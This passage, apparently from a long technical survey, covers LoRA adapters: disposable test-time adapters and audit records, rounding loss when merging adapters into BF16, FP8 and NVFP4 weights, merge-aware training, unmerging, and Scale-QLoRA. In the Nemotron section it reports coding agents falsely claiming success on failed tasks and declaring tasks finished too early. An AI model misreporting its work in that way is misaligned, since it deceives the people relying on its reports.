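Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, use written notes instead of weight updates. The model records what worked and what failed, and reads these notes before later attempts. This method beat the published adapter results on all five mathematical problems they tried. With Qwen3-8B on three of those problems, it took 5 to 7 hours per problem instead of about 12, not counting the time to score answers, and used over 80% less computation. The differences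 in score were often tiny, such as 0.380927 against 0.380932 on the Erdős problem, and the adapter scores came from earlier papers, not new runs. Even so, adding adapter training to the notes made results worse on both problems where they tried it. For searches like these, a disposable adapter may be unnecessary, and written notes are much easier to archive and inspect.

### Serving disposable adapters

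These are the designs with a reported cost:

| Method | What it trains | What happens to the update | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | LoRA, rank 128 | Temporary, with a new adapter for each puzzle | About 7 minutes per puzzle, including answering |
| Temp-LoRA | LoRA, rank 64 | Destroyed at the end of the text | From 1.67 seconds per 1,024 tokens |
| TTT-Discover | LoRA, rank 32 | Not part of the result | About $500 per problem |
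| Jiang and colleagues | LoRA, rank 32, on a small model | Not part of the result | About $120 per problem |

Researchers who study model serving have begun to count short-lived adapters as a workload. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026), a study of 62 papers, lists adapters generated on demand from a task description or document, and adapters that training loops constantly revise.

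*EpiLoRA* (2026) describes a general system for serving many adapters, both to users and during reinforcement learning. With one adapter and one request at a time on an NVIDIA H100, its adapter calculations add 0.4 milliseconds of GPU time per token, compared with 1.9 for vLLM and about 3 for SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. The tests also cover 32 tenants on one server. EpiLoRA's advantage in each layer shrinks as a batch mixes more adapters, which is a drawback for test-time training because each task has its own adapter.

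A server for disposable adapters also needs capacity to train them. Temp-LoRA can train the next version of its adapter in a separate process while the model keeps generating text, then hot-swap it in. Each task's adapter needs a unique name so that the prefix cache doesn't reuse another customer's results.

### What deletion prevents and what it destroys

The base model's weights are exactly the same after a thousand tasks as they were before the first. Mistakes can't accumulate in them, a badly trained adapter affects only one task, and the operator never has to roll the weights back. But nothing an adapter learns carries over to later tasks, even related ones like the logic puzzles.

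Deleting an adapter also destroys evidence needed to investigate its output. Suppose a bank's system trains an adapter on a customer's loan file, recommends a refusal and deletes the adapter. The customer appeals a month later, and the bank runs the file through the base model recorded in the log. This time the result is an approval. The bank can't tell whether the training went wrong, the software had a fault or someone altered the answer, because the adapted model that produced the recommendation no longer exists.

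The loss matters less when people can check an answer without knowing where it came from. For example, anyone can verify the step function from TTT-Discover by calculating its bound, but there is no such test for a loan recommendation.

#### A minimal record

For lasting adapters, revision records cover most of what an investigator needs. For a disposable one, the system has to write the record before it deletes anything:

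| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Digests of the base and tokenizer | Finding the exact starting model, including any earlier fine-tuning |
| Task data | Rebuilding the training examples |
| Code version and settings | Repeating the transformations, training steps and scale |
| Seed | Repeating the random choices |
| The adapter, or its hash | Rerunning the answer, or checking a retrained copy |
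| The prompt and the answer | Knowing what to reproduce |

Keeping the adapter is the most reliable option, but it can take a lot of space. A rank-128 adapter like those used on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has nearly 300 million parameters, or about 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Saving one for each of the 400 ARC puzzles would take roughly 240 gigabytes, while the puzzles take up very little. A hash takes 32 bytes, but it can only confirm that a copy matches the original.

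Temp-LoRA needs a longer record because a 500,000-token text uses nearly 500 versions of the adapter. If training runs while the model is writing, the record must also include the token at which each version was first used, since that depends on how long training took.

#### Why a seed may not be enough

A seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting values of A and the order of the examples. It doesn't fix the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which can make even an unchanged model's logits vary. During training, a small difference in one update changes the weights used for the next, so the difference can grow. The retrained adapter may behave almost identically and still have a completely different hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the record. Deterministic software can prevent the mismatch, but perhaps only on the same hardware and software version.

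Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training data. Suppose the random number for choosing the next token is 0.60000, and the software picks token A if A's probability is higher than that. If A's probability is 0.60001 in the first run and 0.59999 in the second, the two runs pick different tokens. The rest of the attempt, its score and the next update may then differ too.

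TTT-Discover has other sources of variation. In its GPU task, the reward depends on measured running time, which varies from run to run. Its mathematical tasks have time limits, so a slow program might finish in one run and fail in the next. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also had to correct for differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them.

Saving every attempt and its score avoids most of these problems, since a repeat run can train on the saved attempts instead of generating new ones. Rounding can still change the final adapter slightly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume an average of 16,000 tokens per attempt, so 25,600 attempts come to about 410 million tokens, or 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per token, which is little to store for a $500 run.

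#### Keeping records and deleting private data

The task data may be a medical file or an unpublished manuscript, and the operator may have promised to delete it after use. Keeping a full record breaks that promise, and keeping only the adapter may break it too, because the adapter can contain facts from its training text. The operator also has to delete saved checkpoints, cached keys and values, and backups.

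An operator can encrypt each task's record with a separate key and destroy that key after a set period, such as the time allowed for appeals. Every copy of the record then becomes unreadable, including those in backups. Until then the data still exists, so this doesn't satisfy a customer who wants it gone immediately.

Keeping only a hash of the data retains less private information, but a plain hash can still leak some. If a file differs from a known template only in whether a test was positive or negative, anyone with the hash can try both versions and see which one matches. Mixing a long random value into the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret. The operator could give that value to the customer and delete its own copy along with the data. A customer who later appeals can present the file and the value to prove what data the system used. The bank could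 then try to retrain the adapter, but it might not get the same one.

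## What merging does to the learned update

Many deployers merge a finished adapter into the base weights and release a single ordinary model. In exact arithmetic, the merged model gives the same outputs as the base with the adapter attached. But models store weights as rounded numbers, and rounding can erase most of a small update.

### Why deployers merge

A merged model computes one product per matrix and has no adapter term to add, so it does no extra work per request. Hugging Face gives this as the reason to merge. Mind Lab's merged models generated text faster than the same models with separate adapters. Merging suits a server that runs only one adapter.

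The other reason to merge is that any software that can run the base model can also run the merged model, even if it doesn't support adapters. *Merging LoRA Adapters*, a guide from the cloud provider Nebius, offers a script that writes the merged model as a standard checkpoint directory, which vLLM can load. The script needs the exact base model used in training, but people who download the merged model don't have to match an adapter to a base.

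### How rounding erases a small change

A merged file can't hold W + sBA exactly. It holds

W′ = Q(W + sBA),

where Q rounds every number to the nearest value on the storage format's grid. Most large models use BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. Its grid gets coarser as numbers get larger. Just above 0.5 the step is about 0.0039, and just below 0.5 it is half that.

| Weight before merging | Learned change | Exact sum | Weight after merging | Actual change |
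|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.001 | 0.501 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.003 | 0.503 | 0.5039 | +0.0039 |
| 0.5 | −0.001 | 0.499 | 0.4980 | −0.0020 |
| 0.046875 | +0.001 | 0.047875 | 0.04785 | +0.00098 |

Adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 has no effect, because the sum is closer to 0.5 than to the next representable value and rounds back. Subtracting 0.001 takes the weight just past the midpoint between 0.5 and the next value down, so it rounds down and changes by almost twice the learned amount. On a weight ten times smaller, the same 0.001 change is kept nearly intact. How much of the update survives merging therefore depends on the size of the base weight, which is unrelated to how much the change matters to the model.

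Singh (2026) gives the general rule in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*. The values next to a BF16 weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away, so a change smaller than |w|/512 is always rounded away, and a larger change, up to |w|/256, is rounded away for some weights.

Losing such tiny changes can matter because a layer adds up thousands of them. Suppose an output is the sum of 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 and each multiplied by a weight of 0.5. If an adapter adds 0.001 to every weight, the output rises by about 4.1, but merging the adapter into BF16 weights removes this increase because each weight rounds back to 0.5. A separate adapter avoids this because BF16 can represent 0.001 quite accurately until the software adds it to a much larger number.

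Singh studied the same rounding in ordinary fine-tuning of robot-control models, where it happens at every training step. When the trainer kept the weights only in BF16, rounding erased at least 79% of the weight updates at every step checked. With one model and a low learning rate, keeping the weights in 32-bit precision (FP32) raised the success rate from 5.1% to 80.9%. LoRA is much less exposed to this rounding during training, because small steps accumulate in A and B and are rounded to the base's coarse precision only once, at the merge.

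### What survived in a 120-billion-parameter model

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured the loss on Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. They wanted to correct a few habits that made it fail at long programming tasks, such as repeating a failed step or declaring a task finished too early. They kept the update small to preserve the model's other abilities. They trained a rank-32 adapter on 152 matrices, and the change that reached the released weights had a norm of only 0.003% of the norm of the weights.

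NVIDIA publishes the model in BF16 and in a smaller version that mixes formats. The smaller version stores some of the adapted matrices in FP8, an 8-bit format, and others in NVFP4, a 4-bit one. Sandha and colleagues merged the same adapter into both and divided the norm of the actual change, W′ − W, by the norm of the learned update, sBA:

| Adapted matrices | Share of norm left in BF16 | Format in the smaller version | Share of norm left there |
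|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34% | FP8 | 12% |
| Mamba input (Mamba layers do much of the work of attention in this model) | 32% | FP8 | 8% |
| Shared experts | 37% | NVFP4 | 0% |
| All | 34% | Mixed | 7% |

In BF16, the median learned change was 1.5% of a grid step, and only 2.6% of the weights changed by half a step or more. Those weights account for all of the surviving 34%.

The 34% is the norm of the surviving change relative to the norm of the learned update, not the share of the update that survived. For example, if four weights of 0.5 have learned changes of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003, merging erases the first three changes and increases the fourth to 0.0039. The surviving norm is then 113% of the learned norm. Merging also alters the update's direction. In BF16, the surviving change had a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with the learned update, where 1 means the same direction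 and 0 means a right angle. Multiplying 0.34 by 0.26 shows that only about 9% of the update's length remained along the learned direction. In the FP8 matrices, the cosine similarity was between 0.11 and 0.14.

The 4-bit experts didn't change because the values they can store are so far apart. NVFP4 stores each weight's magnitude as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, multiplied by a scale that a block of 16 weights shares. If the largest weight in a block is 0.6, the scale is 0.1 and the two largest values the block can store are 0.4 and 0.6. A weight of 0.4 has to rise by 0.1, a quarter of its size, before the stored value changes. In the shared experts, 99.9% of the learned changes were below 0.7% of the amount needed to change the stored value. Sandha and colleagues estimate that training with a learning rate 140 times higher would still alter only about 0.1% of the stored values.

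Larger updates survive merging better. When the researchers merged adapters from different points in the same BF16 training run, 7% of the update's norm survived at step 5, 9% at step 10, 34% at step 100 and 38% at the final step, 158. Training for longer or with a higher learning rate would preserve more, but it would also move the model further from its base, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

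### Training on the rounded weights

Sandha and colleagues' solution, merge-aware training, puts the rounding inside the training loop:

1. Add the adapter's delta to the base weights in FP32, and round the sum to the release format. This gives W′.
2. Run the model with W′, copying the serving software's own rounding of intermediate results.
3. Compute the loss. Here it rewarded the right actions, such as commands and tool calls, and penalised drift in the model's reasoning.
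4. Update A and B as if the rounding weren't there.
5. Save checkpoints along the way, pick one whose W′ differs from the base by roughly the intended amount, and release that W′.

Step 4 needs a trick, because rounding is flat between its jumps. A slight change to A or B usually leaves W′ the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and training would never start. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when computing gradients. The layer's output is

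y = W′x + [sB(Ax) − stop(sB(Ax))],

where "stop" marks a copy that the software treats as a constant. The two terms in brackets cancel, so the output is exactly W′x. But only the first of them passes a gradient back, so A and B learn as in ordinary LoRA.

Suppose each training step adds 0.0005 to a weight of 0.5. The stored value stays at 0.5 for three steps. At the fourth, the accumulated change reaches 0.002 and the stored value rounds up to 0.5039. The loss then reflects a change of 0.0039, and if that is too much, training can lower the weight again or compensate elsewhere. Standard LoRA gets no such feedback because the rounding happens after training.

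Merge-aware training helps because the optimiser scores each candidate update by the part that survives merging. It doesn't make more of the update survive. The 34% and the cosine of 0.26 come from an adapter that Sandha and colleagues trained this way.

The method can stall on coarse formats. In one run on the mixed-format model, with the same learning rate for every matrix, the stored weights had barely changed by step 80. None of the values in the 4-bit experts had changed when the researchers stopped the run at step 105. The adapter had grown throughout without affecting the loss. For the released version, they quadrupled the learning rate for the FP8 matrices and adapted some BF16 matrices instead of the 4-bit experts.

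A check before release recomputed all 5.09 billion adapted weights of the BF16 model from the base and the saved adapter, and every one matched the released file. The rest of the model is byte-for-byte identical to NVIDIA's. Open-source tools are also adopting merge-aware training. The training tool Axolotl added it for NVFP4 in July 2026 and for BF16 in October.

### The comparison with standard LoRA

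Sandha and colleagues tested whether merge-aware training makes a difference by training a standard adapter on the same data, in the same order, with the same loss and learning rate, and merging it at the same step, 100. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks for an AI agent, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs to fix.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified | Share of norm left | Cosine with learned update |
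|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, NVIDIA's scores | 60.7 | 71.1 | | |
| Base, rerun by Sandha and colleagues | 63.3 | | | |
| Standard LoRA, merged | 63.5 | 70.5 | 34% | 0.26 |
| Merge-aware | 69.1 | 72.3 | 34% | 0.26 |

The two merged models' weights look almost identical, yet the merge-aware model solved about five more Terminal-Bench tasks per run. The standard adapter gained almost nothing over the rerun base, which is the fairer baseline. The merged standard adapter also claimed success on failed tasks 25.3 times per run, close to the base's 23.7, while the merge-aware model did so 19.8 times. The standard adapter still had some effect after merging. On the tasks that a second model reviewed in detail, the base repeated a failed step in 45% of attempts, the merged standard adapter in 38% and the merge-aware model in 37%.

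Sandha and colleagues conclude that standard LoRA loses most of its gain once merged. Their comparison doesn't fully establish this, because it gives no benchmark score for the standard adapter before merging, so readers can't tell how large the gain was. The standard run also didn't imitate the serving software's rounding in attention. In earlier runs on a smaller model, leaving that out removed more than half of an adapter's gain, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also tested the standard adapter only at step 100, which they had chosen because the merge-aware model did best there on a subset of Terminal-Bench. The result is good evidence for training on the weights that will be deployed, but weaker evidence of how much gain the merge alone removed.

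The mixed-format release gained less, scoring 64.0 on Terminal-Bench compared with 62.8 for its base. Sandha and colleagues think this is because the 4-bit experts couldn't change. In the BF16 version, the expert matrices accounted for 43% of the total change, measured by squared norm.

### An independent check on 51 checkpoints

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared the same adapters before and after merging. They were studying ways to stop a model from changing its answer because of a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Some of their early tools merged each adapter into BF16 weights, although training had kept it separate. Before looking at the results, they decided to accept the merged versions only if both versions gave the same answer to at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and each of the three main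 rates (following the trained hint, following other hints, and accuracy) differed by at most 2 percentage points.

Only 3 of 51 checkpoints passed. The table covers three of the training methods, with three checkpoints for each model. The last two columns show the increase, in points, in how often the merged model followed a misleading hint.

| Training method | Model | Same answer | Trained hint | Other hints |
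|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the answers given without a hint | Gemma 2B | 97.2 to 98.3% | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| | Llama 8B | 97.2 to 98.3% | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Matching attention patterns | Gemma 2B | 98.7 to 99.1% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| | Llama 8B | 97.9 to 98.5% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Gemma 2B | 92.4 to 94.3% | +3.3 | +5.9 |
| | Llama 8B | 94.8 to 95.2% | +1.3 | +2.5 |

For most methods the rates hardly moved, even though dozens of individual answers changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

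Reinforcement learning was the exception. In the worst checkpoint, about 260 answers changed, and on Gemma roughly a fifth of the protection against other hints disappeared. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these updates were small and spread over many weights, so rounding to BF16 erased much of them. Their explanation fits what Sandha and colleagues measured, but Gupta and colleagues didn't measure how much of each update survived.

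The 99% rule is strict, and failing it doesn't prove that a merge lost anything important. A merged model adds numbers in a different order, which can change the output when two answers are nearly tied, even if none of the update is lost. The paper doesn't compare two runs of the same unmerged adapter on different software, which would show how much disagreement to expect from the order of addition alone.

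Merging may also have affected which learning rates Gupta and colleagues chose. They first chose the rates using merged checkpoints, and when they repeated the choice with unmerged ones, two of the ten rates changed. Merging may not be the only cause, because both changes were for Gemma, where the candidate rates had scored almost equally well and the researchers had also changed how they read the model's answers.

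### When merging does little harm

A change much larger than the grid step survives almost intact, because rounding shifts each weight by at most half a step. In *BYOD*, Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) trained an adapter to do much more than correct a few habits. It turned Llama 3.1 8B, which writes from left to right, into a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole block of text over several passes. The adapter had rank 1024 and 436 million parameters. The model averaged 48.7% on nine benchmarks with the adapter attached and 48.3% after merging into BF16.

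Merging clearly didn't undo the conversion. Scores on single benchmarks moved by up to 2.4 points, which is only three of the 125 questions in each. Kuiper and Bagheri say their tests can't separate the effect of merging from ordinary variation, but that comparing the two versions' logits would. They also don't report the norm of the update, so its size has to be inferred from its effects.

Higher precision helps too. In FP32, the grid step just above 0.5 is about 0.00000006, so a change of 0.001 spans nearly 17,000 steps. In Singh's experiments with the smaller robot model, at most 0.2% of the weights stayed the same after a training step when they were stored in FP32. However, a 120-billion-parameter model takes about 480 gigabytes in FP32, compared with 240 in BF16. The merged model also has to stay in FP32 until it runs. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes a case in which an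 FP32 copy kept an update that conversion to BF16 hid. A server that loads an FP32 file and converts it to BF16 would erase small changes in the same way.

An operator can estimate the loss before release by computing W′, which needs only the base and the adapter, and comparing W′ − W with sBA to get the surviving norm and the cosine. If both are close to 1, the merge has hardly altered the update. If they are low, the operator can keep the adapter separate, use a finer format or train with the rounding included. Sandha and colleagues cite an October 2026 change to SGLang's image-generation software that automatically leaves an adapter unmerged when merging would round its update away. Scale-QLoRA, a method for 4-bit models, avoids the problem by changing only the scales.

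### Testing the file that users run

A merged model has different weights from the unmerged base and adapter, so it can give different answers. The merged file loads and runs normally, so the operator gets no warning of this. A test report that lists the digests of the base and the adapter identifies the unmerged model that the evaluator tested. The merged file has its own digest and needs its own tests.

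The difference matters most when the adapter is meant to make the model safer. Suppose a company trains a small adapter to stop its model from giving out customers' addresses, tests it in separate form, and then merges it into a 4-bit model. If none of the stored values change, the company has released the original model, and its test results don't apply. Similarly, Sandha and colleagues cite research in which converting a model to 4 bits undid small updates from unlearning, which trains a model to forget specific material. Each release format needs separate tests because a change that survives in BF16 may disappear in NVFP4.

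Lin and colleagues, whose image adapters competed for capacity, combined several adapters, exported the result as a standalone BF16 model, and evaluated that model again. They report the new scores because the exported model is the version they released and the one people will run.

The tests also have to run on the software that will serve the model. Sandha and colleagues found that leaving the adapter unmerged didn't guarantee the trained behaviour. Their server rounded the base output Wx to BF16 before adding the adapter's term. BF16 values near 100 are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.2 to 100 changes nothing. In measurements on a smaller model, this rounding reduced the adapter to between 40% and 50% of its trained strength. With an earlier adapter for the 120-billion-parameter model, the server ignored 80 of the 232 adapted matrices without reporting an error.

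## Recovering the base or the adapter after a merge

A merged file combines the base and the adapter into a single matrix, W′ = Q(W + sBA). How much of either an operator can recover depends on which other files still exist.

| Kept besides the merged file | Can the base come back? | Can the adapter come back? |
|---|---|---|
| Base and adapter | Exactly | Exactly |
| Base only | Exactly | As an estimate |
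| Adapter only | Approximately | Exactly |
| Neither | No, many bases fit one merged file | No |

### With the base kept

Rolling back to the base takes no arithmetic. The operator loads the original file, compares its digest with the recorded one, and serves it.

If the adapter is lost, subtraction gives an estimate of it:

1. Subtract the base from the merged matrix to get D = W′ − W.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of D, and keep only the r largest singular values and their directions. This is called truncation, and it gives the closest matrix to D of rank at most r.
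3. Split each singular value between two factors by giving each its square root. The result is a B and an A in the usual LoRA layout.

In the 2 by 2 example, subtracting the base rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) from the merged rows (4, −1) and (5, −1) leaves (2, −2) and (4, −4). This matrix has one nonzero singular value, about 6.32, and step 3 gives B ≈ (1.12, 2.25) and A ≈ (1.78, −1.78). The original adapter had B = (1, 2), A = (1, −1) and a scale of 2. Both versions produce the same delta, but the files differ, so a signature made for the original adapter won't be valid for the recovered one. The original α and the split between the factors can't be recovered.

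Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025), in *PHLoRA*, used this method to extract adapters from fully fine-tuned versions of Amazon's Nova models. Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in every direction, so truncation at rank 32 kept only 35 to 44% of the delta's squared norm. Most scores still stayed close to those of the fully fine-tuned models. On TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text, Nova Micro scored 83.5% with the extracted adapter and 85.0% with full fine-tuning. The largest model's score for exact answers fell further, from 62.5% to 55.2%, but recovered to 61.0% at rank 512. Before fine-tuning, the models scored zero on TAT-QA because the prompts didn't specify an answer format, so much of what the adapters had to preserve may have been formatting.

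A merged LoRA adapter should be easier to extract because its delta had a low rank, but rounding complicates this. Subtracting the base weights from the merged weights gives D, the change that the merge wrote into the weights. For a small update, this can be a minor part of what was learned in training. Rounding errors also point in all directions. If they make up much of D, its singular values won't drop clearly after the true rank, and truncation will remove part of the weight change that the merged model was using.

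#### Keeping a few shared components

An operator with many adapters for one base can also store them in compressed form. In *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights*, Alipour and Amiri (2025) take the matching row or column of r numbers from each of n adapters and look for p basis vectors whose weighted sums approximate all n. Storing the basis vectors and weights takes p(r + n) numbers instead of rn. With eight adapters of rank 16 and p = 2, that is 48 numbers instead of 128 for each row or column. A larger p takes more space but rebuilds the adapters more accurately.

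Alipour and Amiri report that this preserves each task's performance much better than ordinary ways of combining adapters. Their comparison somewhat favours their method, because the ordinary methods combined the A and B factors separately, which introduces untrained cross terms. Like COLA's, the rebuilt adapters are approximations, so they need their own tests and digests.

### With only the adapter kept

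If the base weights are gone, subtracting sBA from the merged weights can recover them. Hugging Face's LoRA guide describes `unmerge_adapter` for returning to the base model this way. The result can differ slightly from the original weights because the merge may have moved a weight into a range where representable values are farther apart.

Near a base weight of 0.001, BF16 values are about 0.0000076 apart. Merging an adapter update of 0.004 moves the weight to about 0.005, where BF16 values are about 0.000031 apart, or four times as far. Rounding can shift the sum by up to half of this larger step, which is two of the original steps.

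Suppose the base weight is 130 times the original step and the learned change is 524 times that step, or about 0.004.

1. The exact sum is 654 steps.
2. The merged weight has to be a multiple of 4. The sum is halfway between 652 and 656, and the rule for ties picks 656.
3. Subtracting 524 gives 132, two steps above the original weight.

Base weights of 131, 132, 133 and 134 steps also merge to 656, so subtracting the adapter gives 132 for all five. No better method of subtraction could tell them apart, because the merged weight and the adapter are identical in all five cases.

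Unmerging can even change a weight that the merge did not. In the earlier example, merging a change of 0.001 left a weight of 0.5 as it was, but subtracting 0.001 afterwards turns it into 0.4980. A server that switches between adapters by merging and unmerging can introduce such errors at every switch.

These errors are small, and the restored model usually behaves much like the base. But its digest won't match the base's, so the operator can't prove that it is the base, and old test results don't strictly apply to it.

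Saving the overwritten values before the merge avoids the problem without a full copy of the base. *bf16 absorbs RL-scale updates*, an interactive demonstration, describes a similar list for sending new weights to a server, though a rollback list would hold the old values instead. One step of reinforcement learning changes about 1% of the weights in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a list of positions and new values takes 20 to 35 megabytes, compared with 1.2 gigabytes for the whole model. In the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron merge, about 2.6% of the 5.09 billion adapted weights changed. At six bytes per changed weight, the rollback list would take roughly 0.8 gigabytes, compared with 240 gigabytes for a full BF16 copy.

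### With neither kept

W and sBA can't be recovered from the merged matrix alone, because different pairs can add up to the same matrix. In the 2 by 2 example, a base with rows (3, 0) and (3, 1) plus a delta with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) gives the same merged matrix as the real base and adapter, and this delta has rank 1, as the real one does.

Knowing the adapter's rank narrows down the possible bases very little. Subtracting any matrix of rank r from the merged matrix W′ leaves a possible base, and an n by n matrix of rank r has r(2n − r) free numbers. With n = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 130,816 for each adapted matrix. Someone with a stored digest of the base could use it to confirm a correct guess, but not to find one.

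The base is often a public model. An auditor who suspects which one can subtract its weights from the merged weights. If the guess is right, the difference should be small and, apart from rounding error, concentrated in a few directions. The auditor then has the base and can estimate the adapter from the difference.

Merging also does not reliably keep a base secret. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) found in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that someone with several merged models that share a base can use them to recover it.

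### Scale-QLoRA: a merge that can be undone exactly

The losses described so far come from rounding W + sBA after training. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this rounding by training only numbers that the merged file can store exactly. The method is for models published in a 4-bit format.

#### Codes and scales

NVFP4 stores each weight as a 4-bit code multiplied by an 8-bit scale that its block shares, and one further factor applies to the whole matrix. MXFP4 uses the same codes but has one power-of-two scale for every 32 weights. The codes take up about 90% of the file.

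#### Why the naive merge deleted the adapter

The usual merge converts the 4-bit weights back to higher precision, adds the adapter's delta, and quantizes the sum. On Llama 3.1 8B in NVFP4, this lowered accuracy by up to 39 points.

The base weights are already on the 4-bit grid, so rounding after a merge returns nearly all of them to their original values, as it did in Nemotron's 4-bit experts. In a sample of Llama's matrices, the typical learned change was about 2% of the change needed to reach the next value. A quantizer that searches for the scales and codes with the smallest error also mostly returns the untrained weights. Li and colleagues examined 140,000 blocks, and in 99.4% of them no other block that the format can store was closer to the sum than the original.

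The table gives accuracy on Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. "Merge-aware" means ordinary LoRA trained with the rounding included.

| Model and format | No adapter | Naive merge | Merge-aware | Scale-QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NVFP4 | 49.2 | 55.6 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, NVFP4 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | 73.9 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 91.3 |
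| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | 60.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

The naive merge did little harm to the two MXFP4 models, which is surprising because MXFP4's scales are coarser. Li and colleagues traced this to the rule that picks the scale. On gpt-oss, the tiny changes from the merge pushed 30.2% of the blocks to a new power of two, so all the codes in those blocks had to be recomputed. In one test, merging only those blocks gave 89.6%, about the same as the full merge, while merging only the other blocks gave 74.7%, about the same as no adapter. A quantizer that searched for the smallest error avoided most of these scale changes and lost 17.3 points on Banking77, compared with 0.8 for the simpler rule.

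The merged Llama kept about 15% of its gain, which is more than its almost unchanged weights would suggest, and this remains unexplained. GPTQ, a quantizer that uses sample data to compensate for rounding errors, kept 94% of the gain on the same test, but it writes new codes.

#### Training only the scales

Scale-QLoRA freezes every code and learns a low-rank correction to the grid of scales:

new scale = round(old scale + (α/r)BA)

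Every training step applies the rounding, using the same straight-through estimator as merge-aware training, so the model trains with exactly the scales that will be saved in the file.

Suppose a block has the codes 2, −1 and 3 and a scale of 1, so its weights are 2, −1 and 3. The next larger scale NVFP4 can store is 1.125. If training moves the scale to 1.07, that value rounds to 1.125, and the weights become 2.25, −1.125 and 3.375. Merging writes 1.125 over the old scale and copies the codes. This requires no further rounding, so the merged weights equal the trained ones bit for bit.

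Applying the rounding only at the merge, rather than also during training, lowered the Banking77 score by 18 to 28 points, depending on the run, so freezing the codes alone is not enough.

The restriction is severe in principle, because all the weights in a block grow or shrink together and none can change sign alone. But Li and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between Scale-QLoRA and merge-aware LoRA, and they don't claim that the two are equal. On one task, writing database queries with DeepSeek, Scale-QLoRA scored 70.2% on the first run and 51.8% on a repeat, mostly because the repeat produced more queries that wouldn't run.

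#### Byte-for-byte rollback

To undo the merge, the operator subtracts the change it made to the scales. Li and colleagues did this on Llama, and all 6.0 gigabytes matched the original byte for byte. The merge had altered 4.7% of the scale bytes and none of the codes.

The subtraction has to use the rounded change, which is 0.125 in the example above, not the 0.07 that training produced. Using the unrounded changes left 0.61% of the scale bytes wrong.

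Merge-aware LoRA can't be undone this way, because its merge altered 7.4% of the code bytes and can turn different original codes into the same one. Scale-QLoRA freezes the codes, so comparing them between the base and the merged file is also a simple audit. If any differ, someone tampered with the file or the software failed. This check would not detect a harmful change to the scales.

#### Where a separate adapter does as well or better

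Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the base and the small adapter also gives exact rollback, with any kind of LoRA. Scale-QLoRA allows rollback without a copy of the base, but it needs a record of the scale changes, which took 1.7 gigabytes. Four such records take 6.8 gigabytes, about as much as one copy of the 4-bit base and four ordinary adapters together.

Four Scale-QLoRA models can share one set of codes and take up a third as much space as four separately merged models. A base with four unmerged adapters takes up no more space than that. Switching tasks by overwriting the scales took 0.059 seconds, compared with 7.45 seconds for a merge that requantizes the weights. A server can switch between unmerged adapters at least as quickly as it can overwrite the scales.

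Merging's remaining advantage is speed per request. In one run on Llama, serving the adapter unmerged added 5.6% to prefill latency and 24% to decode latency, or about 28 milliseconds per token. Li and colleagues don't generalise from this run, and the slowdown does vary. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that runs from a solid-state drive with an unmerged 42-megabyte adapter. The adapter added no measurable decoding time, probably because reading weights from the drive takes much longer than the extra arithmetic. That system keeps one read-only base and replaces two files when a new adapter is ready.

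Scale-QLoRA's guarantee also covers only the format the trainer chose. Merging an adapter trained for NVFP4's scales onto power-of-two scales lowered the score by 13.0 points on Banking77 and 8.2 on a news-sorting task. Sandha and colleagues explain that for integer formats that store an offset as well as a scale, an older method, QA-LoRA, merges exactly by folding the adapter into the offsets.

### Repeated merging

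A model that keeps learning may be merged many times. After k merges, ignoring rounding, the total delta is the sum of the k updates, so its rank can be as high as r₁ + … + rₖ. An operator who has the original base can compute this total by subtraction, but can't tell from it what each update contributed.

For example, a total delta with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) could be the sum of two rank-1 updates, one with rows (1, 0), (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0), (0, 1). It could also be the sum of one with rows (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and another with rows (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5). A singular value decomposition can't show which updates were actually added, because it always splits the total into pieces at right angles, and the real updates may not have been at right angles.

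#### Baseten's continuous merging

Baseten's *Write small, learn forever* (2025) takes repeated merging about as far as it can go. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, sketches a server that learns from its users while it answers them:

1. The server attaches a rank-1 adapter and trains it on the same GPUs that handle requests, so new behaviour appears almost at once.
2. Every few seconds, or when traffic is low, it merges the adapter into a spare copy of the model.
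3. It runs a quick test on that copy and moves users over to it.
4. It starts a new adapter and keeps the last K updates, with notes on what produced each one.

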